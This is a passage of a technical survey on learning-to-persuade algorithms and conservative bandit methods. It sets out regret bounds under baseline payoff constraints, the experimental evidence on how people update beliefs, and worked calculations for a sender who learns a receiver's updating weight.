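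No delay helps against a receiver who values all rounds equally. Li and Lin prove that every algorithm then has a case in which regret grows in proportion to T. With a less patient receiver, the minimum regret is still of order 1/(1 − γ). The proof turns the problem into an auction with one buyer, whose private value corresponds to the receiver's belief. The chance that the sender recommends acting when the state is good corresponds to the buyer's chance of getting the item, and the chance that it does so when the state is bad corresponds to the payment. A very patient receiver can choose its behavior over the whole game as if from a menu, and will choose whatever suits its true belief best. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's value cannot extract all of it. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best price earns 0.25 on average, while a seller who knew the value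 would earn 0.50.

The receiver's concern for the future can also help the sender. A sender who knows the receiver's belief can threaten to stop providing useful information after a disobedient action, so the receiver may follow a recommendation that is slightly bad for it now to keep receiving information later. The sender can sometimes earn more this way than the best single-round payoff repeated T times. Li and Lin's second algorithm achieves regret of order log² T even against this higher benchmark. Their theorems don't cover a receiver with an unknown α, though the five refusals show that such a receiver can have the same motive to deceive.

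### How people actually update

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested how people respond to a signaling scheme. They asked 400 online workers 20 questions each. In each question, a computer chose urn X or urn Y and drew a red or blue ball from it. The workers knew the contents of both urns and the prior probability of X, which was 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other. They saw the ball, guessed the urn and earned three cents for each correct guess.

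The experiment used different mixtures of balls to produce the same eight posteriors after a red ball, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups. The groups behaved differently, although perfect Bayesians would have behaved identically. The share choosing X rose gradually with the posterior in an S-shaped curve, whereas rational Bayesians would have switched from Y to X at 0.5. In the group with the higher prior, the sender would have done best with a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, while the standard theory recommends 0.5.

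Tang and Ho fitted a model that combines linear updating, quantal response and a share of workers who guess at random. On held-out data, its sum of squared errors was 0.051 for the lower prior and 0.042 for the higher one. The sum was 0.123 for both priors under a model of Bayesian workers that also allows for random guessing.

These results are good evidence against a perfectly Bayesian receiver, but much weaker evidence for linear updating with a stable α. The Bayesian model predicts a single sudden jump, so almost any smooth curve would fit better. In Tang and Ho's model, beliefs move towards a reference belief that is fitted separately for each group, whereas Pan and colleagues require it to be the prior. Fitting the reference belief makes it impossible to separate weak updating from random mistakes. For example, α = 0.75 with λ = 4 and a reference belief of 0.40 predicts exactly the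 same choices as α = 0.60 with λ = 5 and a reference belief of 0.45.

The S-shaped curve is also an average over many workers, who might each respond erratically or might each have a sharp cutoff in a different place. Safe Exploration could work on a single receiver with a sharp cutoff but would have trouble with an erratic one. Tang and Ho caution that the task was abstract and that nearly all their schemes had only red balls in urn X.

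Research on advice provides far more data on a related quantity. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise the first answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

so it is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. It was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

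The narrow confidence interval applies only to the overall average. Results varied widely between studies and between conditions within a study, with a total standard deviation of about 0.16, so a sender can't assume an α of 0.39 for a new receiver. The true average may also be lower than 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias and because studies usually record a weight of 0 for people who move away from the advice.

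The weight of advice also differs from α, because it measures movement towards another person's estimate, while α measures movement towards the Bayesian posterior. Bailey and colleagues take 0.50 as the rational weight, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces the error. Someone who moves 39 percent of the way when 50 percent would be right has made 78 percent of the correct adjustment, which suggests an α of 0.78. In the small instance, persuasion is impossible at an α of 0.39 but earns the sender about 0.36 per round at 0.78.

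## What a baseline constraint costs in bandit problems

In a standard bandit problem, a cumulative constraint lowers the learner's payoff mostly early on, when the learner has to build up a surplus over the required payoff before it can experiment. Afterwards it can explore almost as freely as a learner with no constraint. The loss grows as the constraint's slack shrinks, and it depends heavily on whether the learner sees the payoffs of the options it didn't choose.

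### Saving first, or saving along the way

Wu and colleagues study a learner with one default arm, whose average payoff b it knows, and K other arms, whose average payoffs could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If b = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, each pull of the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget, and each pull of an arm with an average payoff of 0 uses nine times as much.

The simplest method, BudgetFirst, builds its whole budget at the start, then switches to a standard bandit algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"). In each round, UCB scores every arm by adding a margin to its average payoff so far, then pulls the arm with the highest score. The margin shrinks each time the arm is pulled, so an arm can score high because its average payoff is high or because the learner has rarely tried it.

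Apart from logarithmic factors, UCB's regret over T rounds is of order √(TK), where K is the number of arms other than the default. BudgetFirst plays the default arm until its budget is large enough to cover that regret. With four other arms and 10,000 rounds, √(TK) is 200. Each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget, so the learner needs 200/0.05 = 4,000 of them. If the best arm's payoff is 0.6, each default pull loses 0.1, which adds 400 to UCB's regret of 200 and triples it. If the best arm's payoff were 1, BudgetFirst's regret would be 11 times UCB's. The factor doesn't shrink in a longer game, because the number of default pulls needed grows in proportion to √(TK).

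Conservative UCB, the main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, alternates between saving and exploring. In round t it works as follows.

1. Find the arm that UCB would pull.
2. Make a low estimate of that arm's payoff, equal to its average so far minus a margin, or 0 if that is negative. Add the low estimates for all the choices made in earlier rounds, using b for the default arm.
3. If the total is at least (1 − κ) × b × t, pull the arm. Otherwise, pull the default arm.

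In the example, the learner pulls the default arm nine times and first explores in round 10. After that, it explores whenever even the worst plausible result would satisfy the constraint. The constraint holds in every round if all the confidence intervals are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Why the price is added

With the same probability, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

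√(TKL) + KL/(κb),

where L is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with T and with the required level of confidence. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, and it grows with T only through L. Ignoring L and constants, the price in the example is 4/0.05 = 80, whether the game lasts 10,000 rounds or a million.

The proof bounds the number of default pulls the learner needs. Let g be the gap between the best arm's payoff and the default's. If an arm's payoff is Δ below the best arm's, UCB pulls it about L/Δ² times. When Δ is large, these pulls lower the budget, but by at most about L/Δ in total. When Δ is small, UCB may pull the arm many times, but the arm's payoff exceeds the default's by nearly g, so these pulls raise the budget. In either case, one arm can lower the estimated budget by at most a constant times L/g.

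All K arms together can therefore lower it by about KL/g. A default pull restores κb, so the learner needs about KL/(g × κb) of them. Each loses g compared with the best arm, so g cancels and the total loss is about KL/(κb). A worse default arm loses more per pull, but the learner finds something better sooner and so plays the default less.

The constants in the regret bounds are large. In an example with five arms, the default arm pays 0.5, another pays 0.6 and the other three pay 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, the more detailed bound that Wu and colleagues derive is about 27,500 with their simplest confidence intervals, but a learner who always played the default arm would lose only 1,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 41,000, which starts to be informative because always playing the default arm would lose 100,000.

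The learner doesn't need to know b in advance. It can estimate the default arm's payoff like any other, which only changes a constant in the detailed bound from 6 to 7. A very small slack affects the bound much more. If κ shrinks like 1/T, the learner can lose only a fixed amount over the whole game, and the constraint's part of the bound grows in proportion to T. In a game of a million rounds with the example's four arms, again ignoring L, this part equals the part due to learning at a slack of about 0.004 and exceeds it at any smaller slack.

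### No algorithm can avoid the price

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that meets the constraint, there are payoffs for the other arms at which its regret is at least a constant times the larger of √(TK) and K/(κb). Conservative UCB is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation gives the same K/(κb). Suppose each of the K other arms seems to have a mean payoff slightly below the default's, by ε, but one of them may be ε above it. With noisy payoffs, the learner needs about 1/ε² pulls of an arm to tell which is true. If the arm is worse, these pulls lose about 1/ε, so checking all K arms loses about K/ε. The constraint allows a total loss of κbT, so if ε is below K/(κbT), the learner can't check every arm within this limit and may miss the better one. Missing it loses ε in each of T rounds, or up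 to K/(κb) in total.

This argument and the formal proof both use only the floor on the final total. A company that checked its revenue once, at the end, would face the same lower bound as one that checked every day, but it could explore earlier.

### Much of the cost comes from pessimism

Wu and colleagues simulated five arms with payoffs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each setting. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as κ approached zero. With κ fixed at 0.1, its regret was close to ordinary UCB's in longer games. Knowing the default arm's payoff in advance made only a small difference.

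The slow start comes more from how the algorithm estimates its budget than from the floor. Suppose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and every arm's observed average equals its true average. With the simplest confidence intervals for 10,000 rounds, the algorithm needs 142 pulls of the best arm before its low estimate for that arm rises above zero. By then it has also pulled each of the three poor arms about 74 times. Because it counted these 364 pulls as earning nothing, it made nine default pulls for every one of them, which brings it to round 3,640. Its real budget is then about 174, but it estimates the budget as zero.

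Garcelon and colleagues tested this by giving one version of the algorithm the true budget. That version had almost the same regret as UCB while still obeying the constraint, so uncertainty about the budget caused nearly all of the extra loss.

They then made two changes that don't require such knowledge. The first estimates the budget from the payoffs the learner has received, with one margin for luck in the total. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for every arm. If it has pulled K arms equally often, these margins add up to about √K times the margin for the total, because good luck on one arm tends to offset bad luck on another. The second change applies when the arm UCB would choose is too risky. The learner then looks for another arm that the budget allows and whose score is above the default's payoff, so it can keep learning while it builds up its budget.

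Garcelon and colleagues tested the changes on 70 random problems with ten arms, a slack of 0.05 and a million rounds. In the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, better budget estimates alone cut regret by 43 percent, the new way of choosing arms alone cut it by 12 percent, and the two together cut it by more than 51 percent. They couldn't prove a faster rate, and for ordinary bandits hardly any improvement is possible because Conservative UCB already nearly matches the lower bound. Worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide here to how algorithms compare in practice.

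Du and colleagues go further by using received payoffs with no margin. Their method can wrap any standard bandit algorithm, and it lets that algorithm choose the arm whenever a payoff of zero would still satisfy the baseline constraint.

Although their sample-path guarantee is stronger than Wu and colleagues' guarantee, their bound on the expected number of default pulls grows more slowly with T. It is a constant that doesn't depend on T, while the bound for Conservative UCB can grow like log T.

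The default pulls stop because the gains from exploration eventually outgrow the losses. Suppose the standard algorithm has chosen the arm in m rounds. If it had picked the best arm every time, the learner would be m × (g + κb) above the floor from those rounds. Mistakes and bad luck reduce this lead, but the reduction grows more slowly than m. In the example, g + κb is 0.15. Even if mistakes and bad luck together came to 3√m, the learner would be ahead after 400 exploratory rounds and would never need the default again. The constant depends on the arms and becomes very large if several of them are almost equally good.

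Du and colleagues also consider investors who dislike fluctuations. They score the learner by a weighted average payoff minus the variance of its payoffs, and this score has to stay close to the default's at all times. Switching between arms with different averages adds variance, so the default must score well enough that each pull of it offsets this addition. Under this condition, the constraint again adds only a constant to cumulative regret.

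### An opponent who sets the payoffs

The results so far assume that each arm has a fixed average payoff. In an adversarial bandit problem, the payoffs can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm. The learner randomizes its choices to protect itself, and its regret is the difference between the total payoff of the best single arm in hindsight and its own total.

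Wu and colleagues keep the default arm's payoff fixed and let the opponent choose all the others. Their learner follows a standard adversarial algorithm whenever a payoff of zero would not violate the constraint, and plays the default otherwise. The regret added by the constraint rises from KL/(κb) to about KL²/(κb)². Ignoring L, the added regret in the example is 1,600 instead of 80.

The square appears because the learner can no longer count on good arms to refill the budget, since an arm that gives a high reward in one round may give nothing in the next. The proof finds the point at which the budget built up by t default pulls, κbt, would exceed the algorithm's worst-case regret over t rounds, which is about L × √(tK). This happens at t ≈ KL²/(κb)², and the proof treats every earlier round as a total loss. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm or proof could lower the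 bound, or whether the adversarial problem is really that much harder.

### Arms that share information

A website with thousands of possible advertisements can't test each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* assumes that every option has d known features and that its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, but one pull provides information about every option with similar features. The options and the default's choice may change from round to round.

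The algorithm finds the option with the highest possible payoff under any weights that fit the evidence so far. It plays that option only if the total payoff would stay above the floor under the worst of those weights, and otherwise follows the default policy. Regret has one part of order d × √T × log T, the same as without the constraint, and another from playing the default. The second part depends on the number of features, not the number of options.

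The paper describes this second part as independent of T. That is true for a fixed probability of failure, but Du and colleagues point out that researchers usually let this probability shrink like 1/T, in which case the second part grows with log T.

In simulations with 100 options and four features, the unconstrained algorithm broke the constraint in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, while the conservative algorithm never did. The conservative algorithm also had lower regret in the earliest rounds, because the unconstrained one started with some very poor options. A baseline constraint can therefore help when the game may end early.

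Garcelon and colleagues tested their improved algorithm on joke ratings, where the learner must learn a new user's taste. With a slack of 0.01 and the tenth-best joke as the default, its regret was less than half that of the earlier algorithm. In their version with scheduled checks, the term added by the constraint disappears from the regret bound if the checks are far enough apart.

### Exploring without savings

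Under a per-round constraint, the learner cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a low reward later. If the arms' rewards were unrelated, the learner could play only the default arm, because any untried arm might yield no reward, so a single pull could violate the constraint.

Khezeli and Bitar get around this by letting the learner blend options. In their medical example, each arm is a mixture of treatments, and its effect is the weighted sum of the effects of its ingredients. The learner explores with small random changes:

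choice = (1 − ρ) × safe mixture + ρ × random mixture.

If ρ, the random part's share of the mixture, is small enough, the expected payoff stays above the floor however bad the random part turns out to be. In the simulation, the baseline payoff is 2.24, the floor is 80 percent of that, and the random part can make up 22.4 percent of the mixture. As the learner finds better mixtures that it can trust, it explores around those. It plays the mixture that looks best only if a low estimate of that mixture's payoff is above the floor.

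Small changes make learning slow. Moradipari and colleagues simulate a baseline with a payoff of 0.5 and a slack of 0.2, for which their formula limits the random part to 1/15. Such a change has 1/15 the effect of a full-size experiment but the same noise, so the learner needs 15² = 225 rounds to learn as much as it would from one full-size experiment. Under a cumulative constraint with the same slack, the learner could run a full-size experiment after four default rounds, even if the experiment earned nothing.

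Despite this, the regret grows at about the same rate as without a constraint. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm explores in about √T rounds, and its regret is of order √T × log T. Moradipari and colleagues reduce the number of these cautious rounds to order log T by letting the learner play its preferred option with less information. Their main algorithm also randomizes its ordinary choices, so it keeps learning from them.

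The slack κ affects the constant far more than under a cumulative constraint. In Moradipari and colleagues' bound, the number of cautious rounds can grow like 1/κ⁴, so halving the slack can multiply that number by 16. One factor of 1/κ² comes from the precision the learner needs to be sure that an option is above the floor. The other comes from the size of the permitted changes, which shrink in proportion to κ. If the learner knows that the best option beats the baseline by a clear margin, it needs less precision, and the number of cautious rounds grows only like about 1/κ².

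Khezeli and Bitar compared their algorithm with the one from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* in 250 simulated runs. Their algorithm stayed above the floor in every round of every run, while the other fell below it early on, which its cumulative constraint allows. Staying above the floor made their algorithm's regret grow faster at first, but the growth slowed later. They also mention methods for payoffs that vary smoothly but not linearly with the learner's choice. These methods met similar per-round constraints but had no proven regret bounds at the time.

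### When the learner sees every payoff

An investor can see how every stock performed today, including those they didn't buy. Learning theorists call this full information, and it lets a learner protect a default with almost no loss in performance.

A version of an algorithm called Prod shows why. Give the default a starting weight of 1 − η, where η is a small number, and divide the remaining η equally among K other options. In each round, the learner chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies each option's weight by

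1 + η × (option's payoff − default's payoff).

The default's weight stays at 1 − η. The sum of all the weights starts at 1 and is multiplied in each round by 1 + η × (learner's expected payoff − default's payoff). The sum shrinks whenever the learner's expected payoff is below the default's, but it can't fall below the default's weight. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's total expected loss against the default is therefore at most −ln(1 − η)/η, which is just over 1 for small η.

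The weight of any other option limits the sum in the same way, so the regret against that option is at most ln(K/η)/η + ηT. With four other options, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.025, the learner loses at most 1.02 against the default and at most about 453 against the best option. It can stay with the default and move away only as fast as the evidence about the other options justifies.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) traces this line of work to Even-Dar and colleagues, who in 2008 combined low regret against the best option with constant regret against a fixed default mixture of options. Hu and colleagues also require the algorithm to adapt when each option has a stable average and one is better than the rest by a gap Δ, so that its regret is of order 1/Δ instead of √T. Earlier algorithms either adapted in this way or protected the default,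 but did not do both.

COMPASS-Hedge mixes the default with an ordinary learning algorithm. It continually estimates how much regret the environment is causing and doubles the estimate when observed losses exceed it. The estimate determines how much weight the default gets, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance whether its environment is stable or hostile. The loss against the default is of order log² T in every environment the theory covers. Regret against the best of A options is of order √(T × log A) × log² T in a hostile environment and log A × log² T/Δ in a stable one. The theory allows an opponent to react to the learner's past choices, but only to a limited extent.

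The logarithms make the bound weak at ordinary horizons. With five options and 10,000 rounds, √(T × log A) × log² T is about 10,800 before any constant, while no learner could lose more than 10,000. The result shows that the three goals are compatible as T grows, but not that the algorithm would do well in a short game.

### What bandit feedback takes away

A bandit learner sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls, so it learns nothing about the other arms while it plays the default. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that, with K arms and T rounds, if the learner's worst-case regret against the default is at most D, then its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order TK/D.

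This comes from the same calculation as the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, with D in place of the permitted loss κbT. A learner who can lose only D can't afford to check for improvements smaller than about K/D, and missing one of that size loses TK/D over the game. For four other arms and 10,000 rounds, the trade-off looks like this, ignoring constants:

| Worst-case loss against the default | Worst-case regret against some other arm |
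|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 |
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the learner protects the default so strictly that it may gain nothing from the other arms. With full information, it could have kept its loss against the default to at most 1.02 and its regret against every other arm below 453.

Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". He uses an algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS to show that they can't be improved by more than a constant factor. It scores arms much as UCB does, but subtracts a fixed penalty from each arm's score, equal to the regret permitted for that arm divided by T. In the second row of the table, the penalty would be 0.01 for the default and 0.04 for every other arm, so the learner prefers another arm only if its score before the penalty exceeds the default's by more than 0.03. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, Unbalanced MOSS had low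 regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

The trade-off explains why a slack proportional to the baseline adds much less regret than a fixed allowance. With κ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the permitted loss grows by 0.05 per round and reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds, which is more than the learner needs, while a fixed allowance of 20 stays at 20. An allowance that grows only logarithmically, like the one in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, is nearly as tight. If the default is a single arm and the learner sees only its own payoffs, no algorithm can stay within such an allowance and also achieve regret of order √T.

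The learner can explore without losing anything against the default, simply by following it, if the default itself gives every arm a positive probability. Hu and colleagues describe a bandit result by Müller and colleagues that protects the default under this condition. For example, a default that picked each of five arms a fifth of the time would try each one about 2,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

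Lattimore's lower bound also depends on noise. If each arm gave the same payoff every time it was pulled, the learner could find the best arm by pulling each one once. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it would lose at most K relative to the default, and it would never have to choose between protecting the default and finding a better arm.

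## A guaranteed baseline for the sender

In the small instance, full disclosure is a natural default for the sender. It gives the sender a payoff of 0.25 per round against every receiver with α of at least 0.467. How much would the sender lose by learning α while guaranteeing itself that payoff, or most of it?

Published work on learning to persuade doesn't seem to answer this. Pan and colleagues, Li and Lin, and *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* all measure regret and don't guarantee the sender a minimum payoff. Other work does study guaranteed payoffs. For example, *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) considers a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs only approximately and maximizes its own worst-case payoff. But as Li and Lin point out, such studies typically cover a single round, so the sender has no chance to learn.

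*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) has the closest result. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who might also hear a witness. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanor with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. Suppose sentences run from 2 to 10 years. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 likely, and gives a longer sentence the more likely a felony is. She gives the maximum if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanor.

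Without a witness, the prosecutor does best by pooling all guilty defendants with half the innocent ones, for an average sentence of 7.5 years. A hostile witness who knows the truth can reduce this almost to zero by occasionally revealing a felony, which leaves the judge just under 2/3 sure of guilt in all other cases. Full disclosure guarantees 3 years, and no scheme can guarantee more, because the witness can always reveal everything. But revealing only whether the defendant is guilty also guarantees 3 years, and it yields 5 years if no witness appears. Dworczak and Pavan's sender finds all the schemes with the best guarantee, then picks the one that does best if things go as expected.

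Pan and colleagues' formulas for probes and the budget Wu and colleagues define for bandits together determine how much a sender who can learn loses by guaranteeing a baseline. The results for the small instance are calculations from those formulas, not published theorems. They concern expected payoffs and, unless stated otherwise, assume that the true α is 0.70 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds.

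### Is the baseline really known?

If α is below 0.467, the sender's payoff is zero under every scheme, including full disclosure. A marketplace that had promised its investors 0.25 per round could not keep that promise with such a merchant.

The sender can check for this by disclosing fully until state 1 occurs, which takes four rounds on average and loses no payoff. If the receiver then takes action 1, α is at least 0.467 and the baseline is secure. If it takes action 0, persuasion is impossible, so the sender had no payoff to lose. From here on, we assume the sender has ruled out every α below 0.467.

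### With no slack, learning never starts

Suppose κ = 0, so the sender may never fall below 0.25 per round, and α could be anywhere from 0.467 to 1. A receiver with α = 0.467 takes action 1 only at a posterior of 1. The sender can produce that posterior in at most a quarter of rounds, and reaches a quarter only by revealing state 1 every time it occurs. Any other scheme would give the sender less than 0.25 per round against this receiver, so full disclosure is the only scheme that guarantees the baseline.

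A sender that always discloses fully learns nothing more about α, because every receiver in the range responds to full disclosure in the same way. It also builds up no budget, since its payoff is exactly the floor. Its regret after T rounds is T/12, or about 833 over 10,000 rounds, and would be twice as high if α were 1.

A small fixed reserve changes this. Compared with full disclosure, a failed probe of m loses ν(m), which is less than 1, and Safe Exploration fails at most five probes in 10,000 rounds. With a reserve of 5, the sender could cover every failure on average and run the algorithm unchanged, for a regret of 5.7. In the bandit trade-off that Lattimore describes, a learner with four other arms and an allowance of 5 could have a regret of about 8,000, ignoring constants. The sender does better because the receiver's responses contain no noise.

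The reserve can't be arbitrarily small, though. If α is 0.467, every informative signal gives the sender at least 0.60 less than full disclosure would, because no receiver acts on a posterior lower than that. A reserve of 0.30 therefore gives the sender at most an even chance of ever seeing an informative signal. Until it sees one, it can't tell this receiver from one with α = 0.70, so its regret still grows in proportion to T.

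### Saving up for a failed probe

With a slack of 0.1, the floor is 0.225 per round. Each round of full disclosure adds 0.025 to the sender's budget, and each round of a failing probe subtracts 0.225. The sender therefore needs nine rounds of full disclosure for every round of a probe that might fail. These are the average costs of the first three different values that Safe Exploration tries:

| Value probed | Result | Rounds of probing | Rounds of saving | Regret from saving |
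|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.967 | Fails | 2.4 | 22 | 1.8 |
| 0.717 | Fails | 3.0 | 27 | 2.2 |
| 0.529 | Works | 3.6 | 33 | 2.7 |

The sender should check its budget before each risky round and return to full disclosure when the budget is below 0.225. Saving for 22 rounds and then running the first probe to its end wouldn't guarantee the baseline, because the wait for a high signal is random. Savings of 0.55 cover two rounds of the probe but not a third, and 35 percent of the time the high signal hasn't arrived after two.

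Conservative UCB makes the same kind of check, but it has to use cautious estimates of the payoffs from its earlier choices. The sender can calculate its payoffs more exactly. It counts each round of an unfinished probe as having zero payoff. If the receiver then accepts, the sender knows that α is at least m and that each of those rounds had an expected payoff of 0.25/ν(m). When the receiver accepts 0.529, replacing the zeros with this expected payoff gives the sender a budget of about 1.0 on average, which is usually enough for the next probe.

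Saving also adds much less regret from then on, because the sender can use a better scheme than full disclosure. Once the sender knows that α is at least 0.654, the interval-safe scheme gives it 0.318 per round, only 0.015 less than the best scheme. Each such round adds 0.093 to the budget, almost four times as much as full disclosure. All the saving after the first accepted probe adds about 0.5 to regret. In total, the constraint raises regret from 5.7 to about 13.

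The size of the first step matters more with the constraint than without it. With a first step of 1/16, the sender would also avoid the 49 rounds of saving for the first two failures, and its regret would be only about 7. A small first step is still worse if α is 1.

### Why the cost doesn't grow with T

For any fixed α above 0.467, the cumulative constraint adds regret of order 1/κ, regardless of the game's length T. Before the first accepted probe, each risky round requires (1 − κ)/κ rounds of full disclosure, and the number of failures depends on how far α is above 0.467, not on T. With κ = 0.1, these early rounds of full disclosure add less than 8 to regret for any α. With κ = 0.01, the sender needs 99 rounds of full disclosure for each risky one, and total regret for α = 0.70 rises to about 80.

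After the first accepted probe, the sender has a scheme with a payoff above 0.25 and can build up a budget even without slack. A longer game may have more failures, but the loss from each round of saving is proportional to the distance between α and the lower end of the interval. That distance shrinks so quickly from phase to phase that the losses from all later saving add up to a constant.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general reason. They calculate how much budget a learner needs before it can explore freely. If g is the gap between the best option and the baseline b, the learner needs the largest value that

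(regret from exploring so far) − (κb + g) × (rounds of exploring so far)

ever reaches. As in Du and colleagues' method, the gains from exploring eventually outgrow the losses, so the required budget doesn't depend on T. Yang and colleagues show that a learner who knows g can therefore save far less than BudgetFirst does and still match the best possible rate.

In the small instance, κb + g is 0.025 + 0.083, or about 0.108. The required budget peaks at 1.2 on average, after the probes at 0.967 and 0.717 fail. Accumulating that much takes 49 rounds of full disclosure. A sender who doesn't know g has to accumulate for 33 more rounds in case the probe at 0.529 fails too, although it succeeds.

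No sender can avoid a loss of order 1/κ. If α were 0.467, each informative signal would lose at least 0.60, while the floor allows the total loss to grow by only 0.25 × κ per round. With κ = 0.1, the sender therefore has at most a one-half chance of having seen an informative signal by round 12. Until it sees one, a sender facing α = 0.70 has to behave the same way as one facing α = 0.467, so it can't start learning sooner.

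### Probing a little in every round

Under a per-round constraint, the sender can't save. It can, however, mix a probe with the interval-safe scheme and announce the mixture as a single scheme. If the probe's share of the probability is ρ and the interval-safe scheme pays w, the sender earns at least (1 − ρ) × w even if the probe fails. This stays above the floor as long as

ρ ≤ 1 − (1 − κ) × 0.25/w.

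Suppose the sender knows that α is at least 0.654 and has no slack. Then w is 0.318, and the probe's share can be at most 1 − 0.25/0.318, or about 21 percent. To probe 0.658, the sender announces a scheme with three signals. The first has a posterior of 0.785 and occurs in 25 percent of rounds, the second has a posterior of 0.782 and occurs in about 7 percent, and the third has a posterior of 0. Every receiver still under consideration accepts the first signal, so the sender earns at least 0.25. Only the second signal tests α. The receiver must be able to tell these two signals apart, because otherwise it would respond to their average posterior.

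The informative signal now takes about 14.5 rounds to arrive instead of 3.1. As the lower end of the interval approaches 0.70, the permitted share rises to 25 percent, so the search takes between four and five times as long as without the constraint. In the extra rounds, the sender plays the interval-safe scheme, whose loss is proportional to the distance from α. The total loss from safe choices in a phase is therefore larger by a constant factor, and a failed probe still loses at most 1, spread over more rounds. The loss in each phase is still at most a constant, and regret still grows like log log T.

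This works without slack because the interval-safe scheme now guarantees more than the baseline, which stays at 0.25. If the marketplace's investors raised the baseline to 0.318 as soon as the sender could guarantee that much, the permitted share would fall to zero and learning would stop again.

At the start, the sender does need some slack. With κ = 0.1, the probe's share can be 10 percent, so the first probe takes about 24 rounds on average, with 22 rounds of full disclosure and 2.4 of probing, the same as under the cumulative constraint. Until the first accepted probe, the per-round constraint is no worse for the sender than the cumulative one, because the sender has no surplus to carry forward.

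The sender also avoids much of the delay that Moradipari and colleagues' learner faces, because it runs full-strength experiments less often instead of making each one smaller. Cutting the probability of an experiment to 1/15 makes learning take 15 times as long, whereas cutting its size to 1/15 would make learning take 225 times as long. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) also mix a safe policy with an exploratory one in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. They prove that their constraint adds a separate term to regret and leaves the main rate unchanged.

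### What the sender gets for its money

| Rule | Expected regret | Expected payoff against the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Exploration, unmodified | 5.7 | Total below the 90 percent floor for about 31 rounds |
| Cumulative constraint, κ = 0.1 | 13 | Total never below the floor |
| Per-round constraint, κ = 0.1 | 15 | No round below the floor |
| Either constraint, κ = 0 | 833 | Every round exactly at the floor |

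The unmodified algorithm earns nothing from its first two probes, which last 5.4 rounds on average. Its total payoff then recovers and stays above the floor from about round 31, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the constraints protect the sender only briefly at the start. Moving from no constraint to the strictest one with slack lowers the sender's payoff by only about 0.3 percent of the roughly 3,333 that a sender who knew α would earn. However, the search takes about 2,000 rounds under the per-round constraint, compared with 620 without it.

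The unmodified algorithm is probably the better choice for a marketplace with cash reserves. A marketplace that could not survive five rounds without income would have good reason to accept the cost of the guarantee, but it would also need protection from bad luck, because a floor on expected payoffs does not prevent a run of rounds without income. Even full disclosure goes five rounds without earning anything almost a quarter of the time.

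### Full disclosure in larger games

Full disclosure is a less reliable baseline when there are more states and actions. In the example with three kinds of order, suppose again that the marketplace gets a payoff of 1 if the merchant runs the general check. A merchant who learns that a password was stolen runs that check only if α is at least about 0.72. In that case, full disclosure gives the marketplace an expected payoff of 0.27, the prior probability of a stolen password. If α is lower, full disclosure gives it nothing, even where other schemes would give it a high payoff. If α could be anywhere from 0.557 to 1, no posterior leads the merchant to run the general check for every α in that range, so the marketplace has no guaranteed payoff to protect.

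A marketplace that knows α is at least 0.72 is better off than the sender in the small instance. It can pool both kinds of fraud with a few honest orders, and every merchant in the range will run the general check. Its payoff is then about 0.56 per round, more than twice the baseline. Full disclosure has the same weakness in Dworczak and Pavan's example, where the prosecutor also gains by pooling two states that it would separate.

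The marketplace can therefore start learning immediately, even with κ = 0. It could give about half the probability to a threshold test and still earn 0.27 if the test yielded nothing. The early tests in Pan and colleagues' general algorithm, which ignore payoff, would then take about twice as long but never reduce the marketplace's payoff below its baseline. The impossibility in the small instance arises because the baseline there is already the most the sender can guarantee.

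## Protecting the receiver while the sender learns

The constraints so far protect the learner's own payoff. But when a sender experiments, the receiver has to act on the results and may have no say in how much risk the sender takes.

### What the receiver gains and loses

In the small instance, a failed probe leaves the receiver no worse off than silence, because the receiver takes action 0 and gets 0 in both cases. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that if the receiver updates linearly, with α no higher than 1, no signaling scheme leaves it worse off on average than silence.

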